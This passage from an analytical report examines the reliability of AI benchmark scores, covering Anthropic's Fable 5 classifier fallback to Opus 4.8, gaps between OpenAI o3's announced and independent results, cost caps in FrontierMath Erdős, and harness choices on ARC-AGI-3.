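which makes w about 15%, or between 13% and 17% after allowing for rounding. With 35% diverted, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. The 35% may refer to a different set of tasks or runs, but it cannot describe the ones behind these three scores.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 25% of the diverted tasks, which made up 15% of the total, while the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6%. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 1 point on the tasks it did alone and by more than 7 points on the diverted ones. More than half of its overall deficit of 2 points therefore came from the diverted tasks.

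These gaps are too small to rank the two models. Even on all 1,167 tasks that passed Sun and colleagues' quality checks, a pass rate of 22% has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 1.7 points. On the 122 tasks that Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, lists for version 1.1, the standard error of a single score is 3.8 points.

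Comparing agents on the same tasks can still bias the scores. When a model answers a single question, the classifier screens the prompt before the model starts, so a refusal depends only on the question. During a long task, the classifiers also check what the agent writes and finds. An agent that gets stuck and starts probing the system may be more likely to trigger the cybersecurity filter than one that goes straight to the solution. Dropping diverted tasks would then remove some of Fable 5's worst attempts but keep all of its competitors' bad attempts on the remaining tasks. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect for Fable 5. The all-task score avoids this bias, but it combines the work of two models.

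### Scores for models that outsiders cannot use

Independent testers could not buy access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) repeated the company's statement that the new model outscored those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. Anthropic says in its system card that it tested Mythos 5 for some results and Fable 5 for others, labelling each, and that it took most figures for competing models from their makers or public leaderboards. A reader may therefore be comparing an unfiltered Anthropic model that few people can use with a competitor's public product tested under different conditions.

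Anthropic reports that Fable 5's scores are broadly comparable to Mythos 5's where the classifiers do not trigger, so independent results for Fable 5 in areas such as mathematics are also evidence about Mythos 5. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8, so its results are weak evidence of what Mythos 5 can do. For Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities, the public has to rely on Anthropic and the outside testers it invites, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

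On June 12, even Fable 5 became unavailable. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" them for all customers to comply, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Epoch AI published its evaluation of Fable 5 the same day, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

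For 19 days, Fable 5 held leading places in public rankings although no customer could use it and no tester could repeat a run. Artificial Analysis normally checks early results by buying the public model under another name, but it had only three days to do so before access ended. Testers with complete logs could still correct grading mistakes or recalculate a score with refusals as failures, but they could no longer find out which model had answered each question unless they had already recorded it.

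Anthropic had added a new cybersecurity classifier by the time Fable 5 returned, so the scores were still not fully reproducible. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, repeated its tests and described the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by more than 10 points to 54.8%.

| Part of the APEX tests | June | July |
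|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in observability, where the model has to find faults in a running system from its logs and other data. The new classifier flagged more harmless debugging requests, and Opus 4.8 answered them. Fable 5 remained first on APEX-SWE, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank to 9.5 points from the 20 that Mercor announced in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Results on APEX-Agents barely changed, which suggests that the underlying model was the same and that the classifier caused the drop. A score for Fable 5 therefore needs a date as well as a model name, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

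A model's score can also drop because the index changed, even if the model didn't get worse. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June and 60 in late July, but by then its index combined nine evaluations instead of ten, so the two scores are on different scales.

### What Anthropic changed in later models

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, addressed several of the testers' complaints. It has no retention rule, and ARC Prize had verified scores ready on the day of release. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, questions on biology and chemistry no longer trigger fallback, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields than Fable 5. Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but less often. Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index and Fable 5 scored 60. Fable 5's score still included answers from Opus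 4.8, so the gap partly reflects differences in filtering.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it responded to customers who had objected to the storage of their data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the automated monitoring but lets customers hold the stored data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic is introducing it in stages, and the temporary zero-retention offer is meant to cover customers until it is available to them. The filters also seem to have become more permissive. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails and remarked that "it does security work now".

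Anthropic still stores data from Fable 5.2, the November version, for 30 days by default, but it now offers zero retention to organisations it approves. An approved tester can therefore run secret tasks on a Fable model without leaving a copy at Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw the offer, and its classifiers still screen requests from approved organisations.

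## OpenAI's o3, announced and released

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it to customers in April 2025. In independent tests, the released version scored far below the announced figures. o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT, and its best announced score on ARC-AGI-1, 87.5%, is well below the 98.5% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Fable 5.2. The case is still useful because testers published enough figures to check some of the explanations for the gap between o3's announced and independent scores.

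### The December scores

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, announced in a livestream on December 20 that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for other models. He said o3 had achieved this "in aggressive test time settings", according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, but did not describe the settings. OpenAI's chart showed the result as a two-shade bar, with the dark part reaching about 7% and the light part 25%. The opening post of *o3*, a LessWrong discussion from the time, noted that OpenAI had not explained the light part.

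The ARC-AGI-1 result came with more detail, because ARC Prize tested the model and published its own account. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two compute levels that OpenAI chose.

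| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 Semi-Private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens used on Semi-Private tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per Semi-Private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

At the higher level, o3 appears to have used the extra computing to make more attempts of the same length. Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels. On stage, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, had instead described the higher level as asking o3 "to think longer". ARC Prize did not specify how the system chose its final answer from 1,024 candidates.

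OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 tasks. The Semi-Private tasks are separate, so OpenAI had not trained the model on the test. But training on tasks in the same format may have raised its score, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

### What an answer cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the first estimate, $6,677 for the 400 public tasks at the lower computing level. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the higher level but disclosed that this level used about 172 times as much computing, so readers could estimate the cost.

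In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, which was ten times as high. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) pointed out that the lower level rose from $20 to $200 per task and the higher one presumably from $3,000 to $30,000. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* gave the same upper figure, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, put it at $20,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table applies each price to the tokens used on the Semi-Private tasks.

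| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 attempts | Cost per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

(ARC Prize's current table still has one entry at the March price. It lists $66,772 for the lower-level run on the public tasks, which would cost about $8,900 at $80 per million tokens.)

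These are hypothetical retail prices, and OpenAI's actual spending is unknown. The choice of price still mattered because ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 spending limit. At the March price, the lower-level run on the 100 Semi-Private tasks alone would have cost twice that.

Regardless of price, OpenAI used 170 times as many tokens at the higher compute level to gain 12 percentage points. At the latest price, that is about $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

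### The April retests

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score of about 10% for o3 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and the older o3-mini also scored higher than o3.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, on the same Semi-Private set as in December. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, below the 75.7% from December.

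At high effort the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right, or about 30. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing tasks were ones that weaker settings also tended to fail. The score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The released model at high effort might have matched the December version, but ARC Prize could not get enough answers to find out.

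### A different model with less computing

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had released a different model from the one tested in December. The December version handled only text, while the released one also handled images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, although the model's general training data probably included some of the public ones.

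OpenAI also indicated that the released model offered less inference compute than the December version used. The model, its training and its compute all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the drop on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI never released the December version, and no outsider could run it with less compute to separate the causes.

OpenAI's own chart is the best evidence that inference compute affected FrontierMath scores. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. Epoch AI's result for the released o3 is close to the lower score, which OpenAI had shown in December. Outsiders could not reproduce the higher one.

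This also affects the comparison with other labs. Chen compared o3's 25% with less than 2% for all other models, but nobody has shown that those models were run with similarly aggressive settings. If the dark part of the bar was an ordinary single attempt, as the LessWrong post presumed, the better comparison was 7% with less than 2%. That was still a large lead, but much smaller than the one based on the 25% score.

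### Another harness

Epoch AI suggested that a more powerful internal harness might explain a similar gap for o3-mini. The harness made a large difference to that model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which was 39% with an open-source harness and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, according to the launch post by OpenAI (2025).

A Python tool alone probably doesn't explain the gap on FrontierMath, because Epoch AI also lets models run Python. A limit on run length could matter more. Epoch AI's current harness makes a model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens and ends the run at one million. In December, o3 used 57 million tokens per ARC task at the higher compute level. If OpenAI used a similar number on each FrontierMath problem, Epoch AI's current harness could not reproduce the result with any model.

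The effects of more computing and a better harness are therefore hard to separate. The model needs software to organise its attempts and pick an answer, and that software has little effect without enough computing to run the attempts.

### Another set of problems

Crouse mentioned that FrontierMath had changed between the two tests. OpenAI's December score was for a set called FrontierMath 2024-11-26, according to an announcement quoted in the blog post *o3 oh my*. That set had 180 problems, and the newer set Epoch AI used in April had 290. If the added problems were harder, the same model would have scored lower on the newer set.

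This cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on the newer set of 290 problems means 29 were solved. Even if the newer set contained all 180 older problems, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the score on the older set would have been only 16%. A score of 25% requires 45 solved problems.

The assumption that the newer set contains the older one may not be exactly true. Epoch AI made ten problems public and left them out of the 290, as its description in Our World in Data's dataset confirms. In the unlikely case that all ten came from the older set and the released o3 could solve every one, it would have solved 39 of 180 problems, or 22%, which is still below 25%. The change of problems may have contributed a few points, but the model, the computing or the harness must account for the rest.

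### How voting over many attempts raises a score

Majority voting, also called consensus, is one way to use extra computing power. The model attempts the same problem many times, and the harness submits the most common answer, even if it appears in less than half of the attempts. The method suits FrontierMath because software can easily count matching answers.

Suppose an invented model takes a test of 100 problems:

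- On 25 problems it finds the right answer in 36% of its attempts. Its wrong answers are scattered, and none appears in more than 5% of attempts.
- On 10 problems it is right in 10% of its attempts, but it makes the same tempting mistake in 60%.
- It never solves the other 65.

With one attempt per problem, its expected score is 25 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.10, or 10%. If it instead makes 64 attempts at each problem and submits the most common answer, the score rises to 25% with no change to the model. On the first 25 problems, the right answer appears about 23 times and each wrong answer about three times at most, so the model almost always submits the right answer. On the next 10, it submits the tempting mistake.

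The example uses numbers that match the gap for o3, so it shows only that voting could produce such a gap. OpenAI did use voting in the o3-mini launch post, where shaded areas on a chart of competition mathematics show the result of a majority vote over 64 attempts. The LessWrong post contains a guess that the light part of o3's FrontierMath bar had a similar meaning, but Glazer wrote that Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores.

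Voting is a legitimate technique because it needs no answer key, so a customer could use it on a problem whose answer nobody knows. Counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, however, requires someone to recognise the right one. o3-mini's reported 20% on FrontierMath in eight tries seems to have been scored this way. Both kinds of score are misleading if a reader compares them with another model's single-attempt score.

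### The larger gap for o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, and reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high reasoning effort with a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI called its figures provisional.

The change in problems cannot explain this gap either. Epoch AI's score of 11% on 290 problems means about 32 were solved. Even if all of them were in the older set, the score on that set would have been 18%, or 23% with the ten public problems added.

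Voting is also a less likely explanation because OpenAI specified that o3-mini had solved the problems "on the first attempt". Glazer had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring run and described it as an extremely long internal dialogue in which the model caught many of its own mistakes and went back until it found an answer it was confident in. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that level of performance from the model. By this account, OpenAI used the extra computing for longer reasoning rather than for more attempts, as it had on ARC-AGI-1.

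The results by difficulty fit this account. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the problems in the hardest of the three tiers, nearly matching its overall score. Epoch AI ran the model at medium effort and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning may have helped most with the hard problems, though differences between the problem sets could also have contributed.

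OpenAI later shared 29 of o3-mini's full reasoning traces with Epoch AI, and fourteen mathematicians analysed them in *Beyond benchmark scores*. Thirteen of the traces reached a correct answer, and the mathematicians credited the model with great erudition that went beyond memorisation. This is good evidence that the model's successes were real, but it does not confirm the 32%, because a selection of 29 traces may have a different success rate from the whole test.

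### Labs' own scores on GPQA Diamond

To check whether labs routinely exaggerate their scores, as the o3 and o3-mini gaps might suggest, Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science benchmark, with its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight labs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
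| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw no sign that labs had used majority voting. Even Meta's figure for Llama 4 Maverick was consistent with Epoch AI's result, although Meta had promoted that model with another version's Arena rating. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

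The comparison could easily miss a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single lab's score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to stand out. Six of the labs' seven self-published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference for the seven is 1.1 points. Chance or slightly better settings could explain this difference, which is far smaller than the 15 points for o3 or the 21 for o3-mini.

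Choosing one model per lab also left out the known exception, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch AI's. So large gaps can occur on GPQA Diamond too, though they seem rare.

### Where large gaps appear

The large gaps for o3 and o3-mini came from difficult problems that the models solved only some of the time. Extra attempts or longer reasoning can turn many such failures into successes. Most of the models in the table solved at least 70% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, so they had less room to improve. Gains are very small when scores are near the maximum. OpenAI (2025) reports that the released o3, using a Python tool, scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition in single attempts and 100% with a vote over eight attempts.

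The version of the model also matters. Epoch AI's comparison used models it could run, while OpenAI's December figures described a version that customers never received. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution. Even with access to o3-mini, Epoch AI got about a third of OpenAI's score because it could not use the same amount of reasoning.

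Evidence from 2026 is thinner, but the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September allows one comparison. Forlini reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published version gave 99.99%. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize measured 99.9% under one set-up. The published and ARC Prize figures agree far better than those for o3, but both are so close to 100% that they could hardly differ, and the agreement holds only for that set-up.

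In that announcement, OpenAI's Tier 4 FrontierMath score for its older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back within a day, a difference of one problem on a 41-problem test. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed by up to four times as much.

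## FrontierMath Erdős and a fixed budget of $300 per problem

OpenAI never disclosed how much computing o3 used to get its best FrontierMath score, so nobody could give another model the same amount. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on September 1, 2026, sets a spending limit in advance. Each model gets one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. The attempt ends when the model has solved the problem, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

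The problems come from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains the catalogue and chose these 68 from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimated that AI had by then solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

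### Proofs that a computer can check

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so the model has to write a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. It can prove or disprove the conjecture. Google DeepMind's public library of conjectures already contained 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

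*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how the benchmark guards against cheating. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematics software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement without adding assumptions. All models use the same harness. OpenAI had privileged material for the original FrontierMath, but it has none for this benchmark because anyone can download the harness and the problems.

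The disadvantage is that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. The $300 has to cover both finding a proof and translating it, so a model's score depends on its skill in Lean as well as in mathematics.

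### Two solutions against none

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about how many colours certain infinite networks need, for $218, and proved problem 126 for $247. Problem 126 asks how many primes must divide the sums of pairs taken from n different whole numbers. Erdős and a colleague had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Astra raised this lower bound to √n.

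Astra and Fable 5.1 both failed on 66 problems, so only the other two can distinguish them. If neither model were better, they would be equally likely to solve each of those problems, and the same model would solve both half the time. The two-sided exact test therefore gives p = 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. A result of 5 to 0 would give p = 0.06, and 6 to 0 would be needed to get below 0.05. For the models that solved nothing, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but a score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

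Repeated runs provide better evidence. Epoch AI later retried the same problems with Astra, which solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. A fair calculation excludes the first success on each problem, because that success is what drew attention to it. This leaves five successes for Astra and one failure for Fable 5.1 on problem 74, and three successes and one failure on problem 126. If the models were equally good at these problems, the chance that the single failure would be Fable 5.1's is one in six on problem 74, one in four on problem 126, and one in 24 on both. This figure is approximate because the repeated runs used varying setups, but Astra is probably better than Fable 5.1 at these two problems.

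Two problems are still a narrow basis for a claim about mathematics in general. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record score on an Epoch AI index that combines results from mathematics benchmarks. That record is a stronger reason to rank Astra first in mathematics than its 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

### Five solutions for $220,000

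The repeated runs were part of a larger set of extra attempts by the pre-release Astra, with bigger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
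| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. Astra never solved 63 of the problems. Epoch AI tried 56 of those two to five times each, for a total of 172 failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

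Epoch AI keeps the extra solutions out of Astra's score, which remains 3%. It published them because a solution to one of these problems interests mathematicians regardless of how a model found it. But the budgets and setups varied, and some problems got more attempts than others. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. Comparing Astra's five solutions with Fable 5.1's zero would therefore be unfair, because Astra had about 200 attempts and Fable 5.1 had 68.

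Adamczewski and Bloom do not state who paid for the computing. They also do not report making extra attempts with Claude models or offering Anthropic any. OpenAI must have agreed to supply the unreleased model, whose price it had not yet published. The $220,000 was therefore calculated from later list prices, and nobody may have paid that amount. Epoch AI should disclose the arrangement, particularly since OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and is the only customer for the verifiers of Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark.

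Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions come from results that OpenAI obtained with an internal model and published on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These solutions do not count as benchmark scores. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the conditions.

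None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, since their training data ends in June 2026 or earlier. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. That prevents memorisation from raising a score, but it favours newer models. Every model tested so far failed all 51 problems that were still open at the end of October, so a new model that solves just one of them will look better than all its predecessors.

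### How the cap changes the score

The costs in the table allow a rough estimate of Astra's score under other caps. At $200, for example, four of the six attempts at problem 74 and two of the four at problem 126 would have succeeded. One attempt at each problem would then yield 4/6 + 2/4, or about 1.2, solutions on average.

| Cap per attempt | Problems solved at least once within the cap | Expected solutions with one attempt each |
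|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 2 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2 | 2.0 |
| $400 | 3 | 2.3 |
| $500 | 4 | 2.6 |
| $700 | 5 | 2.9 |

The estimate does not distinguish between attempts with different setups, or account for the fact that the model has access to its remaining budget and may work differently under another cap. Still, it shows that $300 is just enough for Astra to solve problems 74 and 126 reliably, while every recorded solution to the other three problems cost more. Raising the cap to $700 would add about one solution per run. How the other four models would do with more than $300 is unknown, so the gap between them and Astra could widen or close.

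Extra spending may matter more in other fields. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. Two models can also swap ranks as the budget grows, if one improves quickly and then stalls while the other starts slowly but keeps improving.

### What a list price does to the test

Epoch AI charges each model's tokens against the $300 at the lab's standard API price. A lab can therefore raise its score by cutting its price, without changing the model. At half of Astra's price, the cheapest solution to problem 1 would have cost about $200 and the one to problem 548 about $180, both under the cap. The solution to problem 571 would have cost $309, just over it.

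In the benchmark run, Astra had no published price, so Epoch AI's harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's price, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore stopped at a nominal $300 but actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI later recalculated every cost and disallowed Astra's solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. At Sol's price, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 instead of 2. The figure of roughly $20,000 for the run assumes that each failed attempt stopped at a true $300. At Astra's actual price, the run cost about $37,000.

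The recalculation does not fully correct the mistake. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Astra might have tried to finish a proof sooner if the display had shown that the budget was nearly gone, so the error may have prevented a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge the problem and chose to keep the run.

A high price per token does not always make a model expensive to use, because some models need fewer tokens. Willison (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' finding that Astra cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding index, even though Astra's tokens cost about twice as much. Astra matched Claude Fable 5's score on that index at less than half the cost per task. If the cost difference is similar in mathematics, the $300 cap bought much less work from Fable 5 than from Astra, and Fable 5's score of zero partly reflects Anthropic's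 prices.

Counting the budget at list prices suits a customer, who pays those prices, but it distorts the comparison for a reader who wants to know which lab has built the more capable model. A list price includes a profit margin or a subsidy of unknown size, and a lab that uses its own model does not pay it.

### Dollars, tokens or hours

A fixed dollar budget favours labs that charge little for what their models achieve. Astra costs $50 per million tokens written, so it can write at most 6 million tokens for $300, and fewer because the budget also covers the text it reads. GPT-5.6 Sol can write nearly twice as many. Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark instead lets each model write a million tokens per attempt. Price changes don't affect that limit, but it favours large, expensive models that accomplish more with each token. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens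 from one model may contain more text than a million from another.

First Proof (2026), a test on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved, gave each of five AI systems 24 hours. Equal time favours fast hardware and harnesses that run many agents at once. Astra used $36 worth of computing on its own, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, used $1,888 under the same time limit. OpenAI also sells a fast mode for Astra that runs at up to twice the speed for twice the price. Fast mode could nearly double the work Astra does in 24 hours, but it would halve the work Astra can do for $300.

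The 72-hour limit in FrontierMath Erdős hardly mattered for Astra, which typically spent around $15 an hour in its successful attempts. At that rate, $300 of actual spending would last about 20 hours, and the $545 to $572 that its failed attempts used would last about 37. With only the time limit, an attempt could have cost about $1,100, and at least one recorded solution to each of the five problems would have fitted within that limit.

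Dollars are the best unit for someone choosing which model to buy. Labs do not disclose how much computing their models use, and dollars, tokens and working time do not measure it directly. A tester can at least record all three for every attempt, so that readers can apply a different cap afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost and working time of each solution, and could add the token counts they already used to recalculate the costs.

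### The cost of a success

Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the expected cost of one success. In the benchmark run, Astra's attempts would have cost about $298 on average under a true $300 cap, and 2 in 68 succeeded, so the expected cost of a solution was about $10,000. That may be a modest price for solving an important open problem, but readers can't tell this from the 3% success rate alone. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success wherever testers can measure success over repeated attempts. In a test of dangerous abilities, for example, a low success rate may still be alarming if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

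First Proof's results show why readers need both the success rate and the cost. Astra alone solved 7 of the 10 problems, at about $5 per success. ProofCouncil solved 9, at $210 per success, so its two additional solutions cost over $900 each. The right choice between them depends on how much those two solutions are worth. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

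Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in OpenAI's October release took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. But OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures was about eleven times higher, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

A buyer also cannot assume that the next success will cost the same as the last, because solving problem 126 a fifth time produces no new theorem and the remaining problems are harder for the model. Epoch AI's attempts solved the first two Erdős problems for roughly $20,000 worth of computing and three more for another $200,000, or about $67,000 each.

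## ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same harness and the same budget. ARC Prize also gave every model the same harness for ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games, until OpenAI objected that this harness lost most of what its models had worked out. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the harness that all labs share and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

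### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games that ARC Prize designed from scratch and launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying moves and watching what changes. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has already learned.

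ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 others, the Semi-Private set, to test models through APIs, and reserves the last 55 for its annual competition. To check that the games were fair, it paid 486 members of the public to try them and kept only games that at least two of ten testers completed.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the human baseline for a level, h, as roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. If the model completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

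(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline, where it would earn only 4%. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. A model completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 64% and 25%, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 20%. The total score is the average over all games, so a model that scores 62.7% has not necessarily solved 62.7% of the games.

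This formula makes the score very sensitive to memory. A model that doesn't retain the rules wastes actions rediscovering them, and the squaring increases the penalty for each wasted action. Such a model is also more likely to fail on the late levels, which carry the most weight.

An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the Semi-Private games.

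### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness

ARC Prize built the benchmark to measure how far current models are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It therefore wants to know how a general model copes with a task nobody has prepared it for. A harness can raise the score by supplying strategies its human designers thought of, without making the model better at learning.

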